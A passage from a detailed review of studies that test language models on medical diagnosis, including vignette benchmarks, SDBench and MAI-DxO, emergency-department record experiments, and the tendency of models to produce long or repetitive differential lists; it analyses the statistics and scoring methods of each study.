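| Doctors with conventional resources, median score | 34% | 74% |
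| Estimated lead of o1-preview over these doctors | 48.4 points | 20.2 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 38.3 to 58.5 | −0.4 to 40.9 |

The estimated leads differ from the simple differences between medians because they come from a statistical model that allows for some cases being harder than others and for each doctor having answered several. For the Landmark cases, the P value was 0.055. If o1-preview and the doctors were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 5.5 times in 100, just above the usual cut-off of 5. The result is compatible with both no difference and a lead of 40 points. It is this uncertain because o1-preview gave one answer to each of six cases.

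The Grey Matters result is statistically much firmer. o1-preview scored 86 per cent in the preprint, which used one answer per case, and 89 per cent in the published paper, which used three, so the high score is unlikely to be due to luck. The objection that the checklist rewards long answers still applies.

Both comparisons have another weakness, which Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge by calling the doctors a historical control. The doctors had answered these cases in earlier studies, and other graders had marked their answers. The new graders used the same checklists but marked only the model's answers, so they presumably knew that a model had written them. If they were slightly more generous than the earlier graders, the model's lead would grow for a reason unrelated to medicine. On the Landmark cases, two of the new graders agreed only moderately (κ = 0.42), so the new and earlier graders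 could also have differed in how generously they marked.

Working conditions may have differed as well. The 25 doctors with conventional resources completed 119 of a possible 150 Landmark cases, and 46 doctors completed 197 of a possible 230 Grey Matters cases. Some may have run out of time or patience, which would not affect a model. Only very lenient grading could produce a lead of 48 points, but a lead of 20 with an interval that includes zero is less reliable. The remedy for differences in grading is to have the same graders mark doctors and models together without knowing which is which, as Brodeur and colleagues did in their emergency department experiment.

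### Cases released in stages

Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each vignette follows a patient's care in order, with questions on the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment, as well as some miscellaneous questions. Answering a question means selecting every correct option from a list. Earlier questions and answers stayed in the model's context throughout a vignette. The researchers ran each model on every vignette three times, and medical students marked the 16,254 responses against the manual's answer key.

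Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80 per cent of the time. The second claim overstates the result. Rao and colleagues define the failure rate as the proportion of questions that a model did not answer fully correctly, meaning that it did not select all the correct options and none of the incorrect ones. A model that found five plausible diseases but added one that the manual had not accepted was therefore scored the same as a model that found none.

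Counting a question as failed unless the model judges every option correctly turns modest errors into very high failure rates. Suppose a question has six options and a model judges each of them correctly three times in four. If the errors are independent, it gets all six right in 0.75⁶, or 18 per cent, of questions and fails the other 82 per cent. The number of options is invented, but the other figures are close to the real ones. Accuracy on the differential questions was around 75 per cent when partial answers earned credit, according to the physician Peter Attia's website.

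Models were still worse at differentials than at final diagnoses, by about 21 percentage points in Rao and colleagues' regression analysis, which used accuracy instead of the failure rate. The gap is substantial but far smaller than the contrast between 90 per cent success and 80 per cent failure suggests. Some of it may come from the format, because a question with several right answers offers more chances for error than a question with one.

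Rao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. Their scores cannot confirm this because a model fails a question whether it selects too few diseases, which would fit the explanation, or too many, which would be the opposite fault. An analysis of which options the models wrongly chose or left out would show how often each error occurred. No clinicians took the test, so the study doesn't show how often a competent doctor would match the manual's key exactly.

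The study's other measure is the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs, or PrIME-LLM score. Its purpose is to reward models that do well at every stage. The accuracy on each of the five types of question becomes a point on one of five axes spreading from a common centre, and lines between neighbouring points form a pentagon. The score is the area of that pentagon divided by the area for a model with 100 per cent on every axis. Two neighbouring accuracies, a and b, form a triangle with an area of ½ab × sin 72°. Adding the five triangles and dividing by the maximum gives:

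PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) ÷ 5

A model with 85 per cent accuracy on all five axes gets a PrIME-LLM score of 0.85², or 0.72. A model with 55 per cent on differentials and 92.5 per cent on everything else has the same average and, after rounding, the same score. The penalty for uneven accuracy is therefore small in the range where these models perform. The formula's main effect is to square the average, which spreads the scores out. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90 and PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78, but the two measures ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from its accuracy on each type of question than from either summary.

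Later models in each family generally scored higher. Models their developers had optimised for reasoning averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, against 0.67 for the others. The team left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search, which made the models easier to compare but probably means the results understate what they could do in ordinary use. The analysis ended in December 2025, so it included no models released in 2026.

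Some evidence suggests that models have struggled with differentials across generations. One of the researchers told Medical Economics that the differential was also the weakest part when the team put the same questions to a model in February 2023, and that models had improved little on it since. The vignettes are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the lack of progress more notable.

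*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports a related weakness on a specialist examination in prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had perfect scores on fact-matching questions, but on questions built around a patient, the best model was up to 25 percentage points less accurate than the chief physician. Brodeur and colleagues mostly compared their model with generalists. A model that beats generalists on a broad set of cases may still be less accurate than a senior specialist in the specialist's own field, and the specialist is often the person who would read its suggestions.

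### When the model has to ask

A doctor meeting a patient has to gather the relevant findings. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built at Microsoft that withholds them at first. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, uses 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, low blood oxygen, shadows on his lung scans, and blood that is 56.9 per cent red cells by volume.

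The test-taker can then ask questions about the history and examination, order specific tests, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the complete file and releases only what the test-taker requests. If the test-taker orders a chest CT, the gatekeeper reports the findings of the scan, but it refuses vague requests and does not interpret results.

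The test-taker may also ask the gatekeeper for tests that the real patient never had. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, which was a hint that the real doctors had taken another path. The team therefore had it invent a result that fitted the rest of the case, without marking it as invented. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its responses, real and invented, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

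A third model grades the final answer from 1 to 5. A 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that any remaining error would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. Adding an unrelated disease to a correct answer lowers the score to 3, which counts as wrong, so a long list of guesses doesn't help the test-taker. Doctors who marked 112 of the same answers disagreed with the third model on five, and in four of those they thought the grading was too strict.

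Microsoft's own entry is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a set of instructions and procedures that runs on top of an existing language model. The model plays five members of a medical panel:

- One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Another picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them.
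- A challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could disprove it.
- A fourth member argues for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
- The last checks that the tests have valid names and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or gives its diagnosis. The 2025 preprint compared accuracy and cost:

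| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limiting cost | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

When the panel ran on a strong model, it mainly reduced costs. The version that limited cost was barely more accurate than o3 alone, which ordered a great many tests, but it cost about 70 per cent less. Accuracy improved more with weaker models, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points.

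o3 was right about as often as o1-preview had been in Brodeur and colleagues' test, even though o3 had to request its facts and commit to one diagnosis while o1-preview received the whole case and could list as many diseases as it liked. The two tests used different models, partly different cases and different definitions of a correct answer, so the figures do not measure what having to ask costs a model. They do make it unlikely that strong models depend on receiving every fact at the start.

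*Science* published the peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on these cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), whereas the preprint had described it as four times as accurate. The ratio is smaller because the doctors worked under different conditions. MAI-DxO scored 83 per cent, generalists without reference material 22 per cent, and doctors who could use textbooks and search the internet 36 per cent, according to a Korean news report, 박's *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (2026). The 36 per cent figure is the fairer comparison, since few doctors would try to diagnose a baffling case from memory.

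It may still be too low. According to 박, the technology site TechCrunch pointed out that the doctors in the test were internists and generalists, whereas a hospital would pass cases this hard to a specialist or a team. The published figures show that the software beats a generalist working alone, but they do not show how it would compare with the group of people who normally solve such cases, which is the group its five-member panel imitates.

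On cases from emergency admissions, also included in the *Science* paper, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and doctors 47 per cent. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French news article, reports that the system's performance depends heavily on the underlying model and that its gains are limited in emergencies. If those gains are measured against the same model without the panel, most of the lead over the emergency doctors comes from the model rather than the panel.

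Microsoft also states that MAI-DxO cuts the estimated cost of diagnosis to a half or a third of the cost with existing systems. In the preprint, the researchers calculated cost by adding $300 for each visit to the price of the tests, which they took from one large US health system's 2023 list. Any number of consecutive questions counted as one visit. The researchers used money partly as a stand-in for other burdens, such as discomfort and delay. Price is a rough measure of these burdens, because a biopsy and a scan with the same price can carry very different risks. The total also leaves out later costs caused by a wrong diagnosis.

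Another limitation is that the gatekeeper makes its invented results fit the case, so an unnecessary test probably returns something normal or harmlessly consistent. In a hospital, the same test might produce a false alarm, leading to further tests and perhaps a wrong diagnosis. SDBench charges a model for ordering too many tests but largely leaves out the confusion they can cause.

### What choosing the facts removes

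Even the short openings in SDBench depend heavily on the writer's judgement about which details matter. The Argentine patient would have had many laboratory results, but his two-sentence opening gives only one: red cells made up 56.9 per cent of his blood, when the normal figure for a man is less than about half. A model given his full record would have to notice that abnormal value among dozens of others. Nori and colleagues also note that the journal's cases tend to contain hindsight, because they are written after the diagnosis is known. A detail such as a recent journey or a pet is more likely to matter in a teaching case than in a clinic, where patients mention many things unrelated to their illness.

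Almost all of these written cases end in a definite disease, often an unusual one, so a model that leans towards unusual diseases will be right more often than it would be in a general practice. No test described here included patients who recovered without a diagnosis or whose symptoms had a trivial cause, so these tests cannot measure how often a model would send healthy people for scans. A study could measure this by adding such patients to the cases and counting the medical tests each model orders for them.

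The writer of a vignette also usually shortens the patient's past illnesses to a line or two and makes clear which problem needs explaining. A model then has few confirmed diagnoses to repeat and little doubt about which question to answer, so redundant listing may be rare in its results, even if it would be common when the same model reads full records. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, lists conflicting evidence and changing circumstances among the other demands that vignettes largely omit.

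Failure on written cases is more informative than success. If a model cannot recognise a disease when an expert has picked out the relevant findings, it is unlikely to do so when they are scattered through a hundred pages of notes. Success shows that the model has the medical knowledge and can connect the facts once it has them. A hospital choosing between models can therefore give them all the same cases and rule out the weak ones with little effort.

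Answering the remaining questions requires studies with patients. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that SDBench is a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft has arranged to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its recommendations with those of the hospital's doctors.

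## Tests on real patient records

Unlike the writer of a vignette, people who write a hospital record usually do not yet know the diagnosis. The record may also mix diseases from decades ago with new ones. Doctors often copy an earlier note into a new one and update only part of it, so "chest pain since Tuesday" may refer to a Tuesday last year. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* describes emergency patients' data as messy and full of random noise.

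Records also have gaps. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) covers 154,834 emergency visits that ended in admission, and includes only what each record contained before admission. The visits came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Every record had the patient's complaint and first vital signs, but only 65 per cent had an imaging report and 16 per cent had laboratory results. The laboratory figure is low partly because the hospital's system usually stamped these results with the time of admission or later. A test built on such data can easily omit facts that the doctors had, or include facts that they did not have yet.

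Using the recorded diagnosis as the reference answer causes further problems. Li and colleagues had a language model check 242,729 recorded emergency diagnoses against the evidence available at admission. It found direct support for 32.7 per cent and indirect support for 37.0 per cent. The other 30.4 per cent depended on later results or on another hospital's files, so nobody could have derived them from the record at admission. The recorded diagnosis can also be wrong, in which case a model loses marks for correctly naming a disease that the patient's doctors missed.

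### The emergency department experiment

Brodeur and colleagues had doctors determine each patient's diagnosis instead of relying on billing codes. They randomly selected 80 patients whom the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess had admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care during a two-week period. The published analysis covers 76 of them. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*, the team gave the model the records without preprocessing them.

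The experiment followed each patient through three points in the visit:

- At triage, the record held the patient's age, sex, complaint and vital signs, along with the nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis.
- After the emergency doctor's evaluation, it also held the history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's written reasoning.
- On admission, the ward or intensive care team added its own history, examination, assessment and plan.

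At each point, two internists and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, wrote ranked differentials from the same text. Two other internists read the entire record, including follow-up visits, agreed on a final diagnosis, and then graded the differentials on the Bond scale. A score of 4 or 5 counted as a success.

The graders did not know who had written each list. Software reduced every answer to at most five disease names and spelled out abbreviations, since writing style might have revealed which lists came from the model. An emergency doctor compared 100 converted lists with the originals and found one error. When guessing whether a person or a model had written a list, one grader answered "can't tell" 83.6 per cent of the time and the other 94.4 per cent. This blinding removes the main weakness of the team's comparisons on written cases, where the graders marked only the model's answers.

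| Successful lists (patients out of 76) | Triage | Emergency doctor's evaluation | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% (51) | 72.4% (55) | 81.6% (62) |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% (42) | 61.8% (47) | 78.9% (60) |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% (38) | 52.6% (40) | 69.7% (53) |

The differences were statistically significant at triage and after the emergency doctor's evaluation, but not at admission. Against the average of the two doctors, o1 led by 11 patients at triage, 11.5 after the evaluation and 5.5 at admission. Brodeur and colleagues describe the gap as widest at triage, which is true only against Physician 1.

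The two graders gave the same score to only 496 of 911 lists (54 per cent, κ = 0.51) and settled the rest by discussion. Their disagreements affect the table only where they differed on whether a list scored at least 4. Because the graders were blinded, inconsistent marking is more likely to have hidden a real difference than to have created one. But it makes small gaps unreliable, such as o1's lead of two patients over Physician 1 at admission. The two doctors differed by seven patients at that point, so the choice of doctor mattered more than the choice between o1 and the better doctor.

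Both comparison doctors were internists working from text, so the study does not show how o1 compares with emergency doctors or with anyone who can see the patient. It also left out everyone the emergency department sent home, which means it cannot show how often the model would diagnose serious disease in people without it.

### Why the lead narrows

By the time a patient is admitted, the notes contain the treating doctors' own diagnoses. This helps both doctors and models, because they can find a disease in the assessment and plan that they would not have thought of at triage. Lopez and colleagues measured the effect on models using published cases. Adding an expert's differential that contained the correct diagnosis raised the share of the models' diagnosis lists that included it by an average of 20.4 percentage points. A misleading differential lowered the share by 5.4 points.

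The model also had less room to improve, because it had missed 25 patients' diagnoses at triage, whereas the two doctors had missed 34 and 38. By admission, o1 had correctly diagnosed a net 11 more patients, and the doctors 18 and 15 more. These gains were 44 per cent of o1's early misses and 53 and 39 per cent of the doctors'. The gap between o1 and the doctors narrowed roughly as one would expect if the extra information helped all three about equally.

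A third possible reason is that broad recall matters most when there is little information about the patient. A short triage note fits dozens of diseases, and a model may be better than a tired doctor at listing the less common ones. The experiment did not separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by deleting the treating doctors' assessments from the later notes and repeating the comparison.

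An old diagnosis can be the clue to a new one, as press accounts of one patient show. TechSpot describes someone with a pulmonary embolism who improved with treatment and then got worse, so doctors suspected the drug was failing. In what appears to be the same case, The Public's Radio reports that the model correctly pointed to the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. Listing "lupus" alone would have been redundant because it was already in the record, but "heart inflammation caused by lupus" was a new and useful hypothesis. Deleting confirmed diagnoses from the input would stop a model from repeating them, but in this case it would also have removed the clue to the correct answer.

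Averages like those in the table can also hide groups of patients for whom the model does badly. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield pointed out that the study did not analyse whether errors were concentrated among elderly patients, people who do not speak English or those with unusual symptoms. On the much larger set of records in *EarlyDx*, every system that Li and colleagues tested did steadily worse as patients got older. One reason may be that older patients usually have more past diagnoses in their records.

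### A hit rate of 97 per cent

Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), of the company Rhazes AI, reported a far higher figure in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*. They gave language models the records of 1,000 randomly selected MIMIC-IV admissions and compared the answers with the hospital's diagnostic codes, which averaged 14.4 per patient. Google's Gemini 2.5 had the highest hit rate, or recall, at 97.4 per cent.

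Chronic diseases already known before admission counted as hits, and the models were instructed to include previous diagnoses. Heart failure, diabetes and kidney failure were among the most common hits and made up 916 of Gemini's 5,767. Some of those patients probably had a new or worsening illness, but the scoring did not separate acute from chronic disease.

However, the models could seldom have copied these answers from the records, because their input left out patients' previous diagnoses and medicines. They had to recognise diabetes from laboratory results, for example. That takes medical knowledge, but the answer is of little use to a doctor who is already treating the patient for diabetes.

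The high percentage also depends on which codes were counted. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, first checked whether the model had named each coded disease or a closely related one. If the model had named neither, GPT-4.1 decided whether the disease could have been inferred from the data and excluded the code if it could not. For Gemini, this excluded 8,482 of the 14,403 codes. Some, such as homelessness, were not diseases, and the data gave no sign of many others.

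Dropping diseases that no one could have inferred is reasonable, but this method checked only the diseases the model had failed to name. The number of diseases counted as inferable therefore depended on the model being tested. For the same patients, it was 5,921 for Gemini and 5,045 for OpenAI's o4-mini. With 4,630 hits, o4-mini had a hit rate of 91.8 per cent. If Gemini's total were used instead, that rate would fall to 78.2 per cent, and the gap between the two models would grow from about 6 percentage points to 19.

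Scores also depended on which model graded the diagnoses, and no clinician reviewed the grades. GPT-4.1's diagnoses scored 99.8 per cent when the older GPT-4 Turbo graded them and 96.8 per cent when GPT-4.1 did. In one case, GPT-4 Turbo credited a model with diagnosing severe obesity because its answer mentioned a breathing problem linked to obesity.

Sarvari and Al-fagih did not measure precision, since hospitals do not bill for every condition and a diagnosis without a code may still be right. This is a fair reason, but extra diagnoses therefore did not lower a model's score. The prompt that produced the 97.4 per cent figure also asked for three alternatives to each main diagnosis wherever others were possible. The result is good evidence that models can recognise common conditions from hospital data, but it is little evidence of whether they can find a disease that the doctors have not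 yet considered.

### Older and newer models on hospital records

An earlier study, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), found that models did much worse than doctors. It used the records of 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients with abdominal pain who had one of four diseases: appendicitis, pancreatitis, inflammation of the gallbladder, or inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall. Privacy rules at the time barred researchers from sending the data to outside companies, so the study tested models based on Meta's open Llama 2 instead of GPT-4. On 80 of the patients, hospital doctors averaged about 88 to 93 per cent accuracy, and the models scored 16 to 25 percentage points lower.

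The models did worse still when they had to request examinations and tests themselves. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy fell from 58.8 to 45.5 per cent. Giving the models more information could also lower their accuracy. Llama 2 Chat diagnosed gallbladder inflammation 18.5 percentage points more accurately from the history and imaging reports alone than from the full set of findings. Even with the normal range beside each laboratory result, it identified only 26.5 per cent of low results as low.

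The team also excluded patients whose history already named the disease, removed the radiologists' conclusions from imaging reports and blanked out remaining mentions of the diagnosis. The models therefore had to work from findings, whereas o1 could read the treating doctors' opinions in the later stages of the emergency experiment. This makes the 2024 test harder in one respect, but choosing among four common diseases is easier than diagnosing any patient who arrives.

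Llama 2 is several generations old, so these scores do not describe current models. Researchers still use the patient cases as a test set. *MedGuideX* (2026) uses 1,000 of them and supplies all the information at once. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) uses all 2,400 and releases findings only on request. Both cover only the same four diseases.

*EarlyDx* is a broader repeat with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Li and colleagues asked the models to list the diagnoses recorded in the emergency department, and the main score counted only diagnoses directly supported by the data. Most models scored below 0.40 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Without further training, the models found 37 to 65 per cent of the diagnoses that appeared word for word in the input, but only 3 to 31 per cent of those they had to infer. These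 ranges include small medical models as well as the leading ones.

A small model trained on 113,814 of these visits did better, with an F1 of 0.51. Training also raised recall of the inferred diagnoses to as much as 56 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that models have the medical knowledge but struggle to turn it into a well-judged diagnosis. Some of the gain probably came from learning which conditions this hospital records, and how many. Trained models reproduced the exact set of recorded diagnoses in 32 to 36 per cent of visits, compared with under 4 per cent for the other models. Local recording habits cannot explain the whole gain, though, because copying the diagnoses of the most similar earlier patient gave an F1 of only 0.13.

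One clinician also diagnosed 1,000 of the patients from the same data. For conditions that need urgent treatment, no model matched the clinician's balance between catching cases and avoiding false alarms. In the emergency experiment, an older model did at least as well as two doctors, but the two studies scored answers differently. *EarlyDx* requires every supported diagnosis and penalises extra ones, whereas Brodeur and colleagues looked for one main disease among five guesses. *EarlyDx* also omits the emergency doctor's notes. The low scores are consistent with those notes supplying much of the answer by the time of admission, but the scoring methods differ too much to be sure.

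These studies also used data from the same hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, which is the source of MIMIC-IV and the site of Brodeur and colleagues' experiment. Even 150,000 records therefore cannot show how well a model would perform on another hospital's patients and ways of writing notes.

### Is early diagnosis a strength or a weakness?

Brodeur and colleagues found that o1 clearly outperformed doctors early in the visit. Rao and colleagues, who devised the PrIME-LLM score, found that models did worst on the differential diagnosis, the earliest step in the study's written cases. Both teams tested o1, so a difference in models cannot fully explain the contrast between these findings.

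| | Emergency experiment | PrIME-LLM study |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 76 real patients | 29 written cases |
| Early task | Name up to five diseases from the triage record | Select every disease that fits |
| Pass mark | The right disease, or one very close, anywhere on the list | All correct options and no incorrect ones |
| Doctors for comparison | Two internists | None |
| Early result | o1 passed in 67.1% of cases, the doctors in 55.3% and 50.0% | Models often failed more than 80% of questions |

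Much of the conflict comes from comparing a model's advantage over doctors with other models' accuracy on their own. In the emergency experiment, too, o1 was least accurate at triage and improved as information arrived, but the doctors were even less accurate at triage. Rao and colleagues did not compare their models with doctors, so those models might also have been ahead. They state that they did not design the study to test this.

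The pass marks account for most of the remaining difference. One wrong entry on an otherwise good list fails the question in Rao and colleagues' test but does not lower the score on the Bond scale. A model can therefore be good at including the right disease early on and still be poor at deciding exactly which diseases belong on the list. The best way to check would be to give doctors the PrIME-LLM questions and mark their answers by the same rule.

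### Whether care would have changed

All of these patients had already received their care, so the tests cannot show what a model's advice would have changed. The doctors whom o1 outperformed at triage were not treating the patients, so its correct lists do not show that the treating team missed anything or took longer to reach the diagnosis.

Even an earlier diagnosis might have made little difference, because a patient with a high fever and dangerously low blood pressure usually receives antibiotics and fluids before anyone knows where the infection is. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often more about how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go than about the exact diagnosis.

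Wrong suggestions are just as hard to assess afterwards. At triage, o1's list contained neither the right disease nor one very close to it for 25 of the 76 patients, although some of those lists may have included a related disease. Doctors might have ignored those lists, or might have ordered unnecessary scans and lost time. The record contains only the results of tests that someone ordered, so researchers cannot tell what would have happened after a different choice.

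In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, says the result confirms the models' diagnostic performance on real clinical data but does not mean that deploying them would improve care. He thinks the most obvious use is to warn doctors early that they may be heading in the wrong direction. A hospital could begin testing this by running a model on new patients without showing doctors its output, and recording whether it names the right disease before the treating team does. Testing whether patients benefit would require showing the warnings to some doctors and not others.

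## Confirmed diagnoses repeated and lists that run too long

Most scores do not account for extra diagnoses on a model's list, so someone has to read the answers to find problems with the lists. In the most detailed review of this kind, excess diagnoses were among the most common problems, but the reviewers did not count how many were diseases the doctor already knew about.

### What reviewers found in unsatisfactory answers

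Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Lung-R1*, trained two small language models to diagnose lung disease and tested them on 300 hospital records that they had kept out of the training data. They then sorted 232 mismatches between the models' answers and the hospital's diagnoses by hand:

| Type of mismatch | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Different name for the same disease | 83 | 36% |
| Too many diagnoses, or no clear main one | 79 | 34% |
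| Main diagnosis missed | 58 | 25% |
| Diagnoses wrongly split or combined | 10 | 4% |
| Wrong conclusion from partly recognised evidence | 2 | 1% |

The 83 differences in wording, such as "pulmonary infection" for "pneumonia", are not medical errors. Excluding them leaves 149 mismatches, 53 per cent of which are over-inclusive answers. The paper does not give the total number of answers reviewed, so these figures cannot be converted to error rates.

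Zeng and colleagues find the result fairly reassuring because most mismatches were not complete failures of diagnosis. They regard the 58 missed diagnoses as the main clinically important failure, which is probably right for the patient. But a doctor who is given a list of several diseases with no clear main diagnosis still has to do the sorting that the model was supposed to help with.

The 79 over-inclusive answers also combine two problems. Some listed several possible diseases without picking one, while others added too many secondary conditions and complications. The added conditions may have included diseases already in the record, but also real illnesses that the reference answer left out. The reference answers averaged only 1.26 diagnoses per patient, and about nine in ten of those diagnoses were respiratory diseases. An answer that correctly mentioned a patient's heart failure could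 therefore have been counted as over-inclusive.

In *ClinicalMC*, Hou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on successive stages of a hospital stay and sorted 200 errors into five categories: excessive tests and treatments, missed changes in the patient's condition, wrong diagnoses, faulty reasoning, and everything else. The first category is only indirect evidence about long differentials, because it concerns plans rather than lists of diseases.

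This category also overlaps with other kinds of error. In one example, an 88-year-old woman went into anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction, during surgery. The model recommended monitoring, adrenaline and fluids, with another drug if her blood pressure stayed low. The reviewers commented that adrenaline, fluids and airway care should come first, and steroids and antihistamines second. Their comment concerns priorities and a missing step at least as much as excess.

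Other reviews had no category for surplus diagnoses, so they could not detect padding. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorted 928 wrong answers from seven models into lack of knowledge, ignored clues, misread clues, poor reasoning and refusal to answer. It reviewed only wrong answers, so it also left out every list that was too long but contained the right disease.

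The best evidence against these complaints comes from primary care in Africa. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers read nearly 1,500 responses to clinicians' notes and judged that 94 per cent offered a new diagnostic insight. For a 25-year-old woman diagnosed only with a cold, the model identified anaemia from her blood results and suggested iron deficiency. The reviewers considered only two responses irrelevant. They more often found the differential too narrow, with partial or incomplete reasoning in 15 per cent of responses.

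These results make it unlikely that the tool mostly repeated what clinicians had written. They are less informative about padding, because the reviewers judged each response as a whole. "Irrelevant" meant grossly out of line with the clinician's note, so a response with one useful suggestion and six needless ones would still have counted as relevant and new.

### How often models repeat a known disease

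A limited search found no study that counts how often language models relist a confirmed diagnosis. The claim that redundant listing is common therefore rests on clinicians' reports and indirect evidence, such as the extra conditions in the lung study.

Interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany give better evidence of why repeats are unhelpful. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports that the trainees mostly worked out their own diagnoses before consulting a model. One trainee wanted to see which diagnoses they had already thought of and which they had not. Listing a disease that is already in the record helps with neither, unless the model adds something about it.

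Counting repeats would take some clinical judgement, because an entry that matches a recorded diagnosis is not always redundant. If "chronic kidney disease" appears in both the patient's record and the model's list, it may be a plain repeat, or the model may have listed it because the disease has reached a new stage. A clinician would need to read the model's explanation to decide, and two clinicians should read the same sample of answers to check that they agree.

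### Reference answers that include old diseases

Some tests give credit for the repetition that doctors complain about. For *medIKAL*, Jia, Duan and colleagues (2024) collected 10,450 Chinese medical records and used the doctors' recorded diagnoses as the reference answers. When they reviewed their system's errors, they found that some doctors had listed past diseases among the current diagnoses even when those diseases were unrelated to the complaint.

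One patient had ulcers in the stomach and duodenum and had already been cured of tuberculosis. The reference answer included "inactive pulmonary tuberculosis". The system named both ulcers but not the tuberculosis, and this counted as an omission.

In another record, a 55-year-old woman came to hospital with a sore throat, laboured breathing and difficulty swallowing, and her history mentioned three years of diabetes. The reference answer has four diagnoses: inflammation of the epiglottis (the flap that covers the windpipe), swelling of the throat, an abscess beside the right tonsil, and type 2 diabetes. A model that listed only the three new problems would have a recall of 75 per cent. Repeating the diabetes from her history would raise recall to 100 per cent without lowering precision.

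The hospital had good reason to record her diabetes, which can affect both the infection and the choice of treatment. As with discharge codes, the problem arises only when such a record is used as the answer key for diagnosing a new complaint. Training a model to reproduce such records may also teach it to repeat earlier diagnoses. The records show that some answer keys include earlier diagnoses, but not that this is why models repeat them in practice.

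### Other possible causes

The prompt may be the cause, since many studies ask for a fixed number of diagnoses. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, doctors saw one main diagnosis and five alternatives for every case. A model that must give six diagnoses will do so even if only two diseases fit. If the prompt also asks for previous diagnoses, as Sarvari and Al-fagih's did, repeated diagnoses show only that the model followed instructions.

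A required number of diagnoses cannot explain every long list, though. In *Human-AI collaboration in large language model-assisted brain MRI differential diagnosis*, people reading brain scans wrote their own questions to a model, about two per case on average. The answers named a mean of 7.59 possible diagnoses per case, but the number varied widely (standard deviation 5.23). Some of the questions may have asked for many possibilities.

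Training may also favour completeness, because developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may prefer long ones. *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?* (Štajduhar, 2026) describes an evaluator who suspected that a language model had written an answer to a patient because it was unusually long and detailed, but still gave it the highest rating. This is a single anecdote about advice to patients, and a doctor reading a differential diagnosis between appointments might rate the same amount of detail differently.

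Half of the reward used to train the lung models depended on how well the diagnosis matched the reference answer, and the other half on whether the model's statements and reasoning steps agreed with a database of medical knowledge. The second half would not penalize a true statement about a condition that the doctor did not ask about. Zeng and colleagues did not test whether this made the answers longer.

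Some models' explanations cite the risk of missing a disease as a reason to diagnose it. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), which tests how models handle contradictory evidence, describes one such error in the case of a 68-year-old man in intensive care. The model's output noted that there was no imaging evidence but still gave "Yes" for the diagnosis in question, citing his confirmed history and the need to avoid underdiagnosis. In another error, a model favoured degenerative changes because no scan had ruled them out. By that logic, almost any disease could go on the list until a test excluded it. These examples suggest a cause but don't demonstrate it, because a model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer.

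*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* attributes the repetition in medical records to templates as well as copying. This repetition could also contribute, because a model may give more weight to an old diagnosis that appears in twenty notes than to a new symptom that appears in one.

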